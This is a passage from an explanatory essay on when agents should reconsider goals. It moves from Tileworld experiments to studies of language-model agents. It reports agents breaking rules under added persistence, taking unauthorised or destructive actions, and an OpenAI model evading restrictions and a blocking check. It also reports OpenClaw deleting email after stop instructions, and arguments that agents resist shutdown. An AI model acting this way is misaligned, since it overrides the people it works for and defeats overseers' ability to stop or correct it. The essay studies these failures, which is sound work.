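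They varied how fast the world changed and how long the agent took to make a plan. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, the most cautious replanned at every step, and others replanned after a fixed number of steps. When planning took a long time, the bold agents scored best because the cautious ones spent so much time planning. The cautious agents caught up when planning took little time and the world changed fast.

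Kinny and Georgeff also tried a bold agent that replanned early only if its target hole vanished. It beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change and planning time in that comparison. Most of the benefit of caution evidently came from noticing when the target vanished, which the agent could do without replanning at every step.

The result is encouraging for engineers, but it depends on two features of Tileworld. One is that, as Cariani notes, the agent always knows where the holes are and what they are worth, so it spends time on replanning but not on looking. To find out about a legal hold, the storage agent would have to open a mailbox or ask somebody.

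The other is that a vanished hole cannot earn points, so an agent that keeps walking towards it lowers its own score. Even an agent with single-minded commitment would turn back, because its goal has become impossible. After the legal hold, however, the records are still there, and each gigabyte the storage agent deletes still counts towards its 100 GB. A Tileworld closer to this case would contain holes that continue to earn the agent points after filling them has begun to cost its owner money, so an agent could get an excellent score while doing a great deal of damage.

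### Deciding at run time whether to deliberate

Kinny and Georgeff's agents each had a fixed policy, but a designer may not know in advance how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), let the agent choose at each step whether to act or deliberate. They adapted a method by Russell and Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action with a value of its own:

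value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

If the value is positive, the agent deliberates. Otherwise it takes the next step of its current plan. Calculating the expected improvement exactly could take longer than deliberating, so the agent has to estimate it. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge used a rough rule, under which the agent carries on if

distance to its target hole < average distance to any square ÷ estimated number of new holes

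Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The right-hand side is 5, so the agent carries on if its target is 4 steps away and deliberates if it is 8 steps away. If it estimates five new holes, the right-hand side falls to 2, and it deliberates at either distance. The agent estimates the number of new holes from how often holes usually appear, rather than by counting them.

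Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide, in runs of 15,000 time steps. Making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent scored higher than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds and lower in fast-changing ones. Their scores were equal at a rate of change of about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80. The adaptive agent outscored both at every rate. As planning time increased, the adaptive agent's score came close to the bold agent's, but it took far fewer steps to reach that score.

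Schut and Wooldridge found that the adaptive agent reconsidered more often when planning took longer, although slower planning would normally be a reason to reconsider less. They explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so its plan is sooner out of date. Another reason may be that their Tileworld rule, unlike the general formula, doesn't penalize the use of time. The rule responds to the extra holes but doesn't count the longer planning time against reconsidering.

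The adaptive agent also has to be given the rate at which holes appear, and the experiments assume that this rate never changes. Schut and Wooldridge called these assumptions demanding and planned to have later agents learn the rate. A company could estimate how often its lawyers issue legal holds and give its storage agent that figure, but the estimate could be badly wrong in the year of a major lawsuit.

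### Triggers that cost almost nothing

Cariani doubts that rules of this kind measure the value of deliberating. The Tileworld rule ignores how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are. It would also need rewriting if the task changed, for example if the agent had to reach a certain number of points as soon as possible. Cariani's deeper objection is to describing the rule as reasoning about reasoning. The agent is running a simple test on its surroundings, and describing this as comparing the expected value of two higher-order options adds little.

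Scoring every alternative in full would be more accurate, but it would cost nearly as much as the deliberation it was supposed to ration. Cariani therefore proposes that the agent compare options only on individual factors that it already knows, or can estimate at almost no cost. He calls these factors "known determinants" of an option's desirability. The agent reconsiders if a new option beats the current one on any single factor by more than a set threshold:

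d(new option) − d(current option) > τ

Here d is the score on one factor and τ is the threshold for that factor. Suppose a Tileworld agent is heading for a hole worth 3 points when one worth 7 appears. The difference is 4, so the agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is 3 but not if it is 5. If it reconsiders, it may still decide that the new hole is too far away. Distance has its own threshold, so a nearby hole can trigger reconsideration even if it is worth little.

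The proposal would work for the storage agent if files under legal hold were labelled as such and the agent preferred to leave them alone. Reading the labels would take almost no effort, and a single labelled file would be enough to make the agent reconsider. But a factor can trigger reconsideration only if it matters to the agent and the agent can easily learn about it. If a legal hold is announced only by email, the agent deletes the files. Cariani defends ignoring factors that are hard to learn about, because otherwise the agent would spend too long working out whether to think. Cariani has not tested the proposal and calls for simulations to compare it with the alternatives.

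In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice* (2000), Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues built a similar trigger into a simulated robot, Milou. Milou collects potato crisps from two rooms in a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. One program chooses which room to visit, and a navigation program plans the route. If the navigation program could not detect that its route had failed, Milou might circle outside a closed door forever.

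Ten times a second, the navigation program calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. "Satisfaction" measures how nearly Milou has reached its destination, and "adequacy" measures how well the current route is working. The program passes both numbers to the one above it, which reconsiders when adequacy drops or satisfaction rises. In the simulation, Milou found the door to the first room closed, and adequacy fell to 0. The navigation program switched to a second route through a cluttered corridor, whose adequacy was only 0.2. Because this was low, the upper program sent Milou to the other room first. When Milou came back, the door was still closed and adequacy dropped again. There was no other room left to visit, so the robot took the corridor.

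This check adds little work because the navigation program uses the numbers anyway. It also leaves the decision to the program that represents the whole sequence of visits, since the navigation program plans for only one destination at a time. But both numbers concern only whether Milou can reach a place. If the factory cancelled the crisp tests while every door was open, adequacy would stay high and Milou would complete its round. A subsystem's progress reports can help the larger system notice that a task is failing, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone still wants it done.

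### Checking by language-model agents

Language-model agents face the same trade-off, since each round of planning uses time and computing power. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to write a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network. It did best in both when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network search, the version that planned at every step doubled back the most. So replanning too often can hurt performance even with unlimited computing power, because the agent keeps abandoning plans before they have time to work.

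Models did not reliably follow an instruction to plan "only when necessary" and tended to plan either always or never. The researchers instead trained a smaller model, first on examples with occasional planning and then by trial and error. Its training objective was the task reward minus a penalty for each piece of text it used for planning. The trial-and-error stage raised the share of plans that the agent appropriately dropped and replaced, as assessed by another language model, from 35% to 41%.

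The agent thus learned to judge when a new plan would add more task reward than the planning penalty removed. Task reward is the right measure in a game, where it is all that anyone wants. If engineers trained a storage agent the same way and rewarded it for freeing space, it would learn to pause when pausing helped it free more space. A pause to ask about legal holds would incur the penalty while adding no reward.

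*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that act only on what they have observed with agents that fill the gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. In one test, the agents had to find a coin in nine-room buildings with hidden connections. Both kinds solved about the same number of problems. The agents that made assumptions had more failed actions, but they needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model when they received accurate statistics about the layouts. Without the statistics, they saved few calls. The models treated the statistics almost as facts, which would be risky if the figures were out of date.

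Huang and colleagues conclude that the right amount of commitment depends on the cost of a model call and the consequences of a failed action. They recommend that an agent rely on assumptions when browsing a familiar website, where it can undo a wrong click, and on observation for work such as automating a laboratory procedure, where a mistake may be irreversible. They have not tested this advice outside their simulations, in which a failed action left the world unchanged and the agent tried again. The developer pays for model calls, but a failed action may harm someone else, such as a customer whose laboratory sample is ruined.

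Agents also skip checks that are available to them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated four models on problems that take 2 to 30 actions. When agents could inspect the current state first, they tended to skip this and commit to actions that could be dangerous or impossible. The most expensive strategies cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. The paper advises developers to add validators, separate programs that block any action whose preconditions do not hold.

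### How often should a subsystem check?

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of whose costs to count can matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any real system. Suppose the storage agent works through old records for months and checks at regular intervals whether the company still wants them deleted. Let:

- c be the cost of one check
- r be the rate at which goals lapse, per hour
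- h be the harm per hour if the agent continues after a lapse
- T be the number of hours between checks

The agent makes 1/T checks an hour, which cost c/T. A lapse is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average the agent continues for T/2 hours before the next check reveals it. Each lapse therefore does harm of hT/2, and with r lapses an hour, this adds rhT/2. In total:

cost per hour ≈ c/T + rhT/2

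Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to T to zero, so that −c/T² + rh/2 = 0. This gives:

T = √(2c/(rh))

With c = 1, r = 0.02 (one lapse every 50 hours) and h = 100, the best interval between checks is √(2/2) = 1 hour. The system then loses 1 an hour to checks and 1 an hour to harm, or 2 in total.

Now suppose the agent counts only 1% of the harm. For example, it might count the time it wastes on files that someone later restores, but not the lost evidence or the fine. It uses h = 1, so its best interval is √(2/0.02) = 10 hours. By its own measure, it loses 0.1 an hour to checks and 0.1 to harm, and any other interval would raise that total of 0.2. With the same interval, the system loses 0.1 an hour to checks and 10 to harm.

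| Share of the harm the agent counts | Interval it chooses | Hourly cost by its own measure | Hourly cost to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 hour | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 2 hours | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 10 hours | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| 0% | Never checks | 0 | Up to 100 after a lapse |

The agent in the third row calculates correctly and is rational by its own measure, but it checks far too seldom for the system it serves. A more capable agent with the same measure would choose the same ten hours, perhaps with a better estimate of how often goals lapse. The measure need not be perfect, since the agent in the second row counts only a quarter of the harm and the system's losses are just 25% above the ideal. But leaving out almost all of the harm makes the losses much larger.

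The same error can also make an agent check too often. Suppose the agent counts all the harm but only 1% of the cost of a check, because checks take up a lawyer's time rather than its own. It will then check every six minutes, and the system will again lose 10.1 an hour, almost all of it to checks. In practice, the lawyer might start approving requests without reading them, which would make the checks worthless.

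Lowering the cost of a check helps even if the agent's measure stays wrong. If c falls from 1 to 0.01, the agent that counts 1% of the harm will check every hour instead of every ten hours, and the cost to the system will fall from 10.1 to 1.01 an hour. That is still about five times the cost at the best interval, which is now six minutes.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that lapses occur at random at a steady rate, that every check detects any lapse that has occurred, and that the harm stops as soon as a check detects the lapse. It also assumes that the agent then gets a new, valid goal, and that two lapses in one interval are unlikely. The last assumption is slightly off for the ten-hour interval. If a second lapse before the next check can do no further harm, the cost to the system is about 9.5 an hour instead of 10.1.

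Regular checks also make less sense when lapses leave visible signs. Cariani argues that an agent should reconsider because something has changed, not merely because time has passed. A timer is useful when news of a change may not arrive, but if every legal hold reliably reached the storage agent as a message, the agent could wait for the message and make no other checks.

The least realistic assumption may be that harm builds up steadily. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database within nine seconds, so an hourly check would almost certainly have come too late. When a single action can do most of the damage, the agent has to check before that action. If the action has probability p of being wrong and would then cause harm H, a check that always catches the mistake is worth making when pH is greater than c.

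Suppose a check costs $1, the action has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, and the harm would be $1,000. The expected harm is $5, so the check is worthwhile for the system. An agent that counts only 1% of the harm calculates an expected harm of $0.05 and skips the check.

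## Persistence in language-model agents

Persistence is the tendency to keep working at a task despite obstacles until it is complete. Developers build it into language-model agents, which would otherwise often stop before finishing. But a persistent agent may also keep working when the obstacle is a rule.

### Agents that stop too early

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested whether agents keep going until they have done a set amount of work. In one kind of task, an agent had to search a software project for 50 or 100 items, such as files or tests, that fitted a description. It succeeded only if enough different items passed a check by a separate program. Two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 but only three of nine with a target of 100. Telling them to keep a checklist of their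 progress did not raise either figure.

Forcing an agent to continue achieves little if it has lost track of what it has already done. The researchers also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a simpler agent on 36 such tasks, with targets from 10 to 100. It completed 17% of them, stopped too early on 58%, and ran out of steps on the other 25%. Most of the items it submitted were duplicates. When the control software prevented it from finishing before it reached the target, it completed 22%. When the software also kept a record of what the agent had submitted and where it had searched, it completed 78%.

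Cai and colleagues count an agent as stopping early if it asks the user a question before reaching the target, and their software blocks such questions. This makes sense for their tasks, which an agent can complete without help. In the storage agent, the same software would block a question about a legal hold.

An agent may also stop because it wrongly concludes that it can't succeed. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) described leaving Claude Code and Codex to work on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Codex almost never stopped, but Claude Code stopped every nine or ten hours and reported that it could not beat the record. Bakouch told Claude Code to continue each time but could not watch it constantly, so it was idle for about a third of the experiment.

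Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment. Both agents beat the best human result of 2,990 steps, and the model running in Claude Code took the record with 2,930. At least some of that model's reports of failure were therefore probably premature. An agent with single-minded commitment drops its goal when it no longer believes it can succeed, so mistakenly believing that it can't is enough to end useful work.

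### How developers add persistence

The simplest way to make an agent persistent is to put the instruction in its prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* warns that GPT-5 can be "overly deferential" and recommends instructions to persist. The sample instructions in the *GPT-5 prompting guide* tell the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" before it hands control back to the user.

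OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to newer models, also contains sample prompts that tell the model to persist, but one of them tells it to stop and check with the user if the scope of the task changes significantly, if something concretely blocks it, if the user needs to make a decision, or before it does anything irreversible or destructive. The last condition would cover the storage agent's deletions, but it depends on the agent recognising that an action is destructive. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, had guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment.

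Training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Suppose a finished task scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the agent meets an obstacle and has a 5% chance of finishing, continuing has an expected score of 0.05, while stopping to report the problem scores 0. Training therefore favours continuing, however small the chance of success. Finishing by breaking a rule also scores 1 unless the scoring program detects the violation.

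Designers could give the agent some credit for stopping with an accurate report. If a report scored 0.1, stopping would be the better choice here. But stopping would also be better on a hard task that the agent had a one-in-twelve chance of completing, so too much credit would make the agent stop early again.

A third method is software that restarts the agent. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a command that lets the user set a condition for completing the task, such as all the tests in a certain folder passing. After each of the agent's turns, a smaller model reads the conversation and classifies the condition as "not yet met", "met" or "impossible". If it is not yet met, the software starts another turn instead of returning control to the user. If it is met or impossible, the goal ends.

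This closely resembles single-minded commitment, although the user can also cancel the goal or add a limit to its condition, such as twenty turns. The software also stops if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. But none of the three verdicts covers a goal that is still possible but no longer worth pursuing. The smaller model can't open files or run commands, so it can consider a legal hold only if the hold has come up in the conversation.

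Codex has a similar feature. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal's text serves as both the starting prompt and the test for completion. If the storage company's instruction left out the records, they would be missing from both.

### Tasks that an agent cannot complete within the rules

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, measured what persistence does when a rule stands in the way of a task. They wrote three tasks of the kind that a company's technical staff might give an agent:

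- **Retention:** bring a store of records under its size limit. Deleting everything that the written procedure allows still leaves the store over the limit, and the other records that the agent could delete are under a legal hold.
- **Release:** put a new version of a program into service. This needs the approval of a release manager, who has not given it.
- **Sharing:** send a partner a list of customers. The privacy policy does not allow the company to share some of the customers on the list.

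The retention task is almost the same as the storage agent's task. In all three tasks, the rule was in documents that came with the task, separate from the user's instruction. The agent could always stop, report the problem and leave everything intact.

The researchers tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model ran 288 times, 48 times in each of six conditions. Two conditions had no user. In one, the agent ran on its ordinary control software. In the other, the researchers added persistence by instructing the agent not to stop until it had fully finished. If it tried to stop before reaching the goal, the software prompted it to continue, up to six times.

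The other four conditions kept the added persistence and included a simulated user, who had a turn whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The silent user gave no response, the assenting user told the agent to continue, and the trusting user said they trusted it to handle the job. The questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. None of them mentioned safety or the rule. A program, not a language model, checked the final state of the files and databases for violations.

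Across all four models, adding persistence raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. It rose in every model.

| Condition | Three open-weight models | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| No user, ordinary software | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, added persistence | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Trusting user | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

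The effect of added persistence varied between tasks. The commercial model never broke the rule in the release task, with or without it. In the retention task, added persistence raised that model's violation rate from zero to 68.8%. The open-weight models broke the release rule in two-thirds of runs even without added persistence, and in almost all runs with it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that violations stay high when the user is silent, assenting or trusting, and that only a questioning user brings them back to about the level seen without added persistence. The evidence is strong for the difference between trusting and questioning users, since the open-weight models committed 94 violations in 144 runs with the trusting user and 60 with the questioning one. It is weaker for the difference between silent and questioning users, because the silent user's total of 68 could be higher only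 by chance, and one of the open-weight models did slightly better with the silent user.

Even the silent user was associated with far fewer violations than no user. One reason may be that in every condition with a user, the agent also paused for approval before its first change to a file or database. The pause did not block violations, but it may have affected what the agent did next.

Few users will question an agent at every step, so the researchers also tested a substitute, instructing the agent to keep notes on what it was doing, why, and what each decision was based on. With added persistence and no user, this lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4% across two of the open-weight models and the commercial one. With a questioning user, the rate for the same three models was 25.0%. The effect of keeping notes seems to vary widely by model. The commercial model's rate fell from 27.1% to 2.1%,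 the same as with a questioning user, while one of the open-weight models stayed at 54.2% even though it kept the notes in every run.

The experiment also shows why developers want persistence. On ten difficult optimisation problems that had no conflicting rule, the same additions raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%, and the agents made about two and a half times as many tool calls. The quality of their solutions stopped improving after the fourth reminder, so developers could probably allow fewer than six reminders with little loss in performance. A questioning user did not reduce performance on these problems.

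Lee and colleagues made every task impossible to complete within the rules, so their figures do not show how often a persistent agent would break a rule in ordinary work. The users were scripts with a few fixed phrases, whereas a real user might notice the legal hold or tire of asking questions. The experiment tested only one commercial model, so it cannot show how such models behave in general. The agent's ordinary software already included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete, so 38.9% is not the rate for agents under no pressure to finish.

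### When a rule makes the goal impossible

A person in the agent's position might say that the retention task can't be done. But a single-minded agent can drop its goal φ before achieving it only when it no longer believes that φ is possible, or in Rao and Georgeff's notation:

¬BEL(optional ◊φ)

In the retention task, φ is "the store is under its limit", and the agent can still achieve this by deleting the records under legal hold.

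To make the rule count, the designer has to include it in the goal. Let κ stand for "the agent has broken no rule so far". The condition for giving up becomes

¬BEL(optional ◊(φ ∧ κ))

The agent now stops when it no longer believes it can reach the limit without breaking a rule. The company could change the storage agent's goal in the same way, from freeing 100 GB to freeing 100 GB without deleting anything under a legal hold. Once the hold covers all the remaining records, the agent can still achieve the original goal but not the revised one. A single-minded agent with the revised goal would stop at 50 GB, provided it knew about the hold.

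The same applies to software that restarts an agent. Anthropic advises users of its goal command to include in the condition anything that must not change, such as "no other test file is modified". If the condition says that the agent must not delete records under a legal hold, the smaller model has a clear reason to return the verdict "impossible". A user who doesn't know about the hold could instead require the agent to follow every rule in the company's documents. Lee and colleagues did not test a goal worded like this.

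Language models do not always interpret a goal so literally. Without added persistence, the commercial model stopped short of violating the rule in all 48 runs, although its instruction did not give the rule priority. It behaved more like an agent with κ already in its goal. With the added messages, which did not mention the rule, it violated the rule in about a quarter of runs. So the same model may follow different commitment rules in practice, depending on the messages its software sends when the model tries to stop.

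### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of a persistent model. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

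In one evaluation, the model worked on the nanoGPT speedrun contest and found a better training method. It was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants publish their results on the public website GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent about an hour looking for a way around the restrictions that kept it from outside systems, then published its results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task when they met the same restrictions.

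OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records used the method. One of those records came from Prime Intellect's experiment, in which Claude Code's model found the entry and credited it.

Lee and colleagues treat this incident as another case of a goal that was impossible under the rules. Publishing on GitHub was impossible under the rules, but the task OpenAI had set was possible, since the model could have posted its results on Slack and stopped. In their retention task, agents broke a rule in a document by following the user's instruction, whereas here the model broke the user's instruction by following a document. In both cases the agent followed whichever text called for more action. A single incident can't establish a general tendency, but this one suggests that telling agents to put the user's instructions first would not solve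 the problem by itself.

The comparison with earlier models is also a reason to be cautious about past safety records. According to OpenAI, the earlier models gave up because they were less persistent and did not find a way out. If so, they behaved well partly because of a weakness that developers were trying to remove.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training a model to remember them helped it follow them for longer. A reminder should help more when a model forgets a constraint than when it remembers the constraint and works around it. In another case that OpenAI describes, a reminder would not have helped. An automatic check blocked a model that was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model continued by another route, stating openly that it was doing so to avoid the check.

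After these incidents, OpenAI paused use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines each whole run, because a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even if each one looks acceptable. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It gave no figures for how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes.

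Lee and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in a different OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to solve the evaluation's tasks.

### Doing more than the user asked

Agents also exceed their instructions on tasks they could complete properly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager if the user's request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the login details for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but in one run Claude Code deleted all five files.

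The researchers tested four coding agents with various models on 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. The share of runs with an overeager action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the agent and model. The control software made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, although its figures leave out runs that timed out, so asking the user does not seem to have greatly reduced the number of tasks completed in these scenarios.

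Agents were also overeager less often when the prompt stated what they were allowed to do. In a set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 3.9% of runs with such a statement and 15.8% without one. With another model, GLM-4.6, the figures were 0.0% and 17.1%. In the larger set of scenarios, which also varied several other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

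*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found a larger effect. Three coding agents each worked on 128 requests, and 13, 54 and 24 of their tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the researchers repeated the requests and stated the scope, no task ended that way. This is good evidence that agents can respect a written limit, but the storage company had not thought to write one.

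Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied a wider range of work, including office tasks, travel, finance and healthcare. The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and developed 286 test tasks from them. In one of their examples, a user asks which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived and deleted some of the emails.

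Four models attempted the tasks, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of control software. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate for each combination ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Combinations that completed more tasks were neither better nor worse at staying within their instructions. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

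In one run, the user asked for a sales or budget target that was in the agent's workspace. The agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, went beyond its task by searching outside the workspace and reading a private finance file. It was still looking for the target when it ran out of steps.

Agents took unauthorised actions in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they did not consult the user. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, control software, reasoning effort and type of work. Asking may not explain the whole difference, since agents may be more likely to ask on tasks where they are already being careful. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading the details.

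Neither Qu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied how persistent the agents were, so their results do not show how much of this behaviour persistence causes. Persistence need not be involved, since an agent can exceed its instructions with its first action. Zhang and colleagues also gave each run only five minutes, which leaves little time for an agent to forget an instruction or keep trying to get past an obstacle. Both groups built their tasks around situations in which agents tend to go wrong, so a rate of about one in five should not be taken as the rate in everyday use. The same applies to *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up designed to elicit overeager behaviour, which recorded it in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

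### Sticking with a goal when free to change it

In the experiments described so far, someone gave the agent its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares the goals that language models and people choose for themselves. In one game, the player repeatedly chooses one of six potions and tries to work out its recipe. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time and gradually learned several recipes. GPT-5 repeated its choice 99% of the time, usually making an easy potion it had already mastered. In a surprise test on all six potions, people gave the correct recipe 64% of the time and GPT-5 28%. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its choice about as often as people did and scored almost perfectly on the test.

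Another game tested when players give up a goal. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish and gets a point for each full net. Each net can hold only one kind of animal, so a player who switches to another kind loses what is already in the net. The number of each animal on offer keeps changing, sometimes suddenly, and switching often earns more points despite the loss. People tend to stay with one animal for too long. GPT-5 stayed even longer than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as persistent as people. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too readily.

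These results come from 2025 models playing simple games, and the models differ too much to support a general claim that language models persist more than people. But the fishing game separates persistence that an agent's objective rewards from persistence that it penalizes. The storage agent's score rises with each record it deletes, so by that measure it has no reason to stop. In the fishing game, any full net earned a point and a player who refused to switch lost points, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to its first choice in 30 of 40 runs. Giving an agent the right objective may therefore not be enough to make it drop a subgoal that no longer serves that objective.

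## Why an instruction to stop may fail

If an agent won't drop a lapsed goal on its own, somebody has to tell it to stop. An administrator who hears about the legal hold could send the storage agent a message to stop deleting records. The message can fail in three ways:

- It may never reach the part of the system that is deleting files, for example because it waits in a queue until the current job ends.
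- The agent may receive the instruction but lose it from its working memory, the text that the language model reads before choosing each action.
- The agent may still have the instruction but weigh it against the task and treat it as an obstacle.

Clearer wording may persuade an agent that is weighing the instruction against its task, but it can't help if the agent never reads the message.

### The OpenClaw inbox

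In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop. Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running it on a Mac mini. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had tried it on a test inbox for weeks, and that it had worked well enough to gain her trust.

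In a post on X on 23 February, quoted by PC Gamer, she wrote that she had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting emails from her real inbox at high speed. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails.

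According to the database, Yue said the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction". A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of an agent's work gets too long, the control software replaces older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model chooses its next action without that instruction. This could also explain why weeks of testing revealed no problem, since a small test inbox might never have filled the record, though this explanation is an inference. According to the website CoClaw, no session logs, full transcript or developer's report are public, so outsiders can't check what the summary contained.

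Compaction would explain why the agent didn't ask for confirmation, but not why it continued after Yue's later messages. The control software may have held those messages until the agent finished a series of actions, or the model may have read them and carried on. The public evidence doesn't show which happened. The agent's reply, "I violated it", is no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's explanation of the deletion.

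Killing the processes worked because an operating system can end a program without the program's cooperation. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) presents a formal model of shutdown that separates the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey, and whether the agent and any sub-agents have shut down. Yue's messages were requests, and killing the processes bypassed the agent's decision whether to obey them. But Yue had to reach the machine first, and killing the processes there would not have stopped a sub-agent running on another computer.

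### Why staying in operation serves almost any goal

An agent that has read and remembered a stop instruction may still have a reason to resist it. Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In the paper's summary, a robot may be indifferent to its own existence and still avoid being switched off, because it has to be running to achieve its goal.

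In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) writes that Omohundro expected agents with very different goals to share four subgoals: becoming more efficient, protecting their goals from change, acquiring resources and staying in operation. Even a program that only plays chess would have a reason to avoid being switched off in the middle of a game.

Suppose the storage agent has deleted 50 GB of its 100 GB target when the administrator tells it to stop. If it stops, it will never reach the target. If its score counts only the gigabytes it deletes, any action that keeps it running has a higher expected score than stopping. Single-minded commitment would also make it keep deleting, as it did when the lawyers announced the hold. But an agent can resist only if it can plan for an interruption, and a thermostat, for example, can't, so it does nothing to stop its owner from unplugging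 it.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the argument considers only one goal at a time. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and some of them may favour stopping. Predicting what it will do requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. This is a fair objection to the claim that capable agents in general will resist shutdown, but it is less reassuring about the storage agent, which has only one goal. A relative goal, held only as long as the company wants the records gone, would give that agent a reason to stop.

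### Corrigibility

An agent could obey every order to stop and still make the orders useless, for example by starting a second program to finish its work. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues therefore required more than obedience. As Carey and Everitt quote them, a "corrigible" agent should:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
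2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

One way to remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown is "utility indifference", which compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. If the administrator stops the storage agent at 50 GB, the agent receives credit for the other 50 GB and so gains nothing by resisting. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that such an agent would dismantle the switch if it could put the switch's computing resources to even slightly better use.

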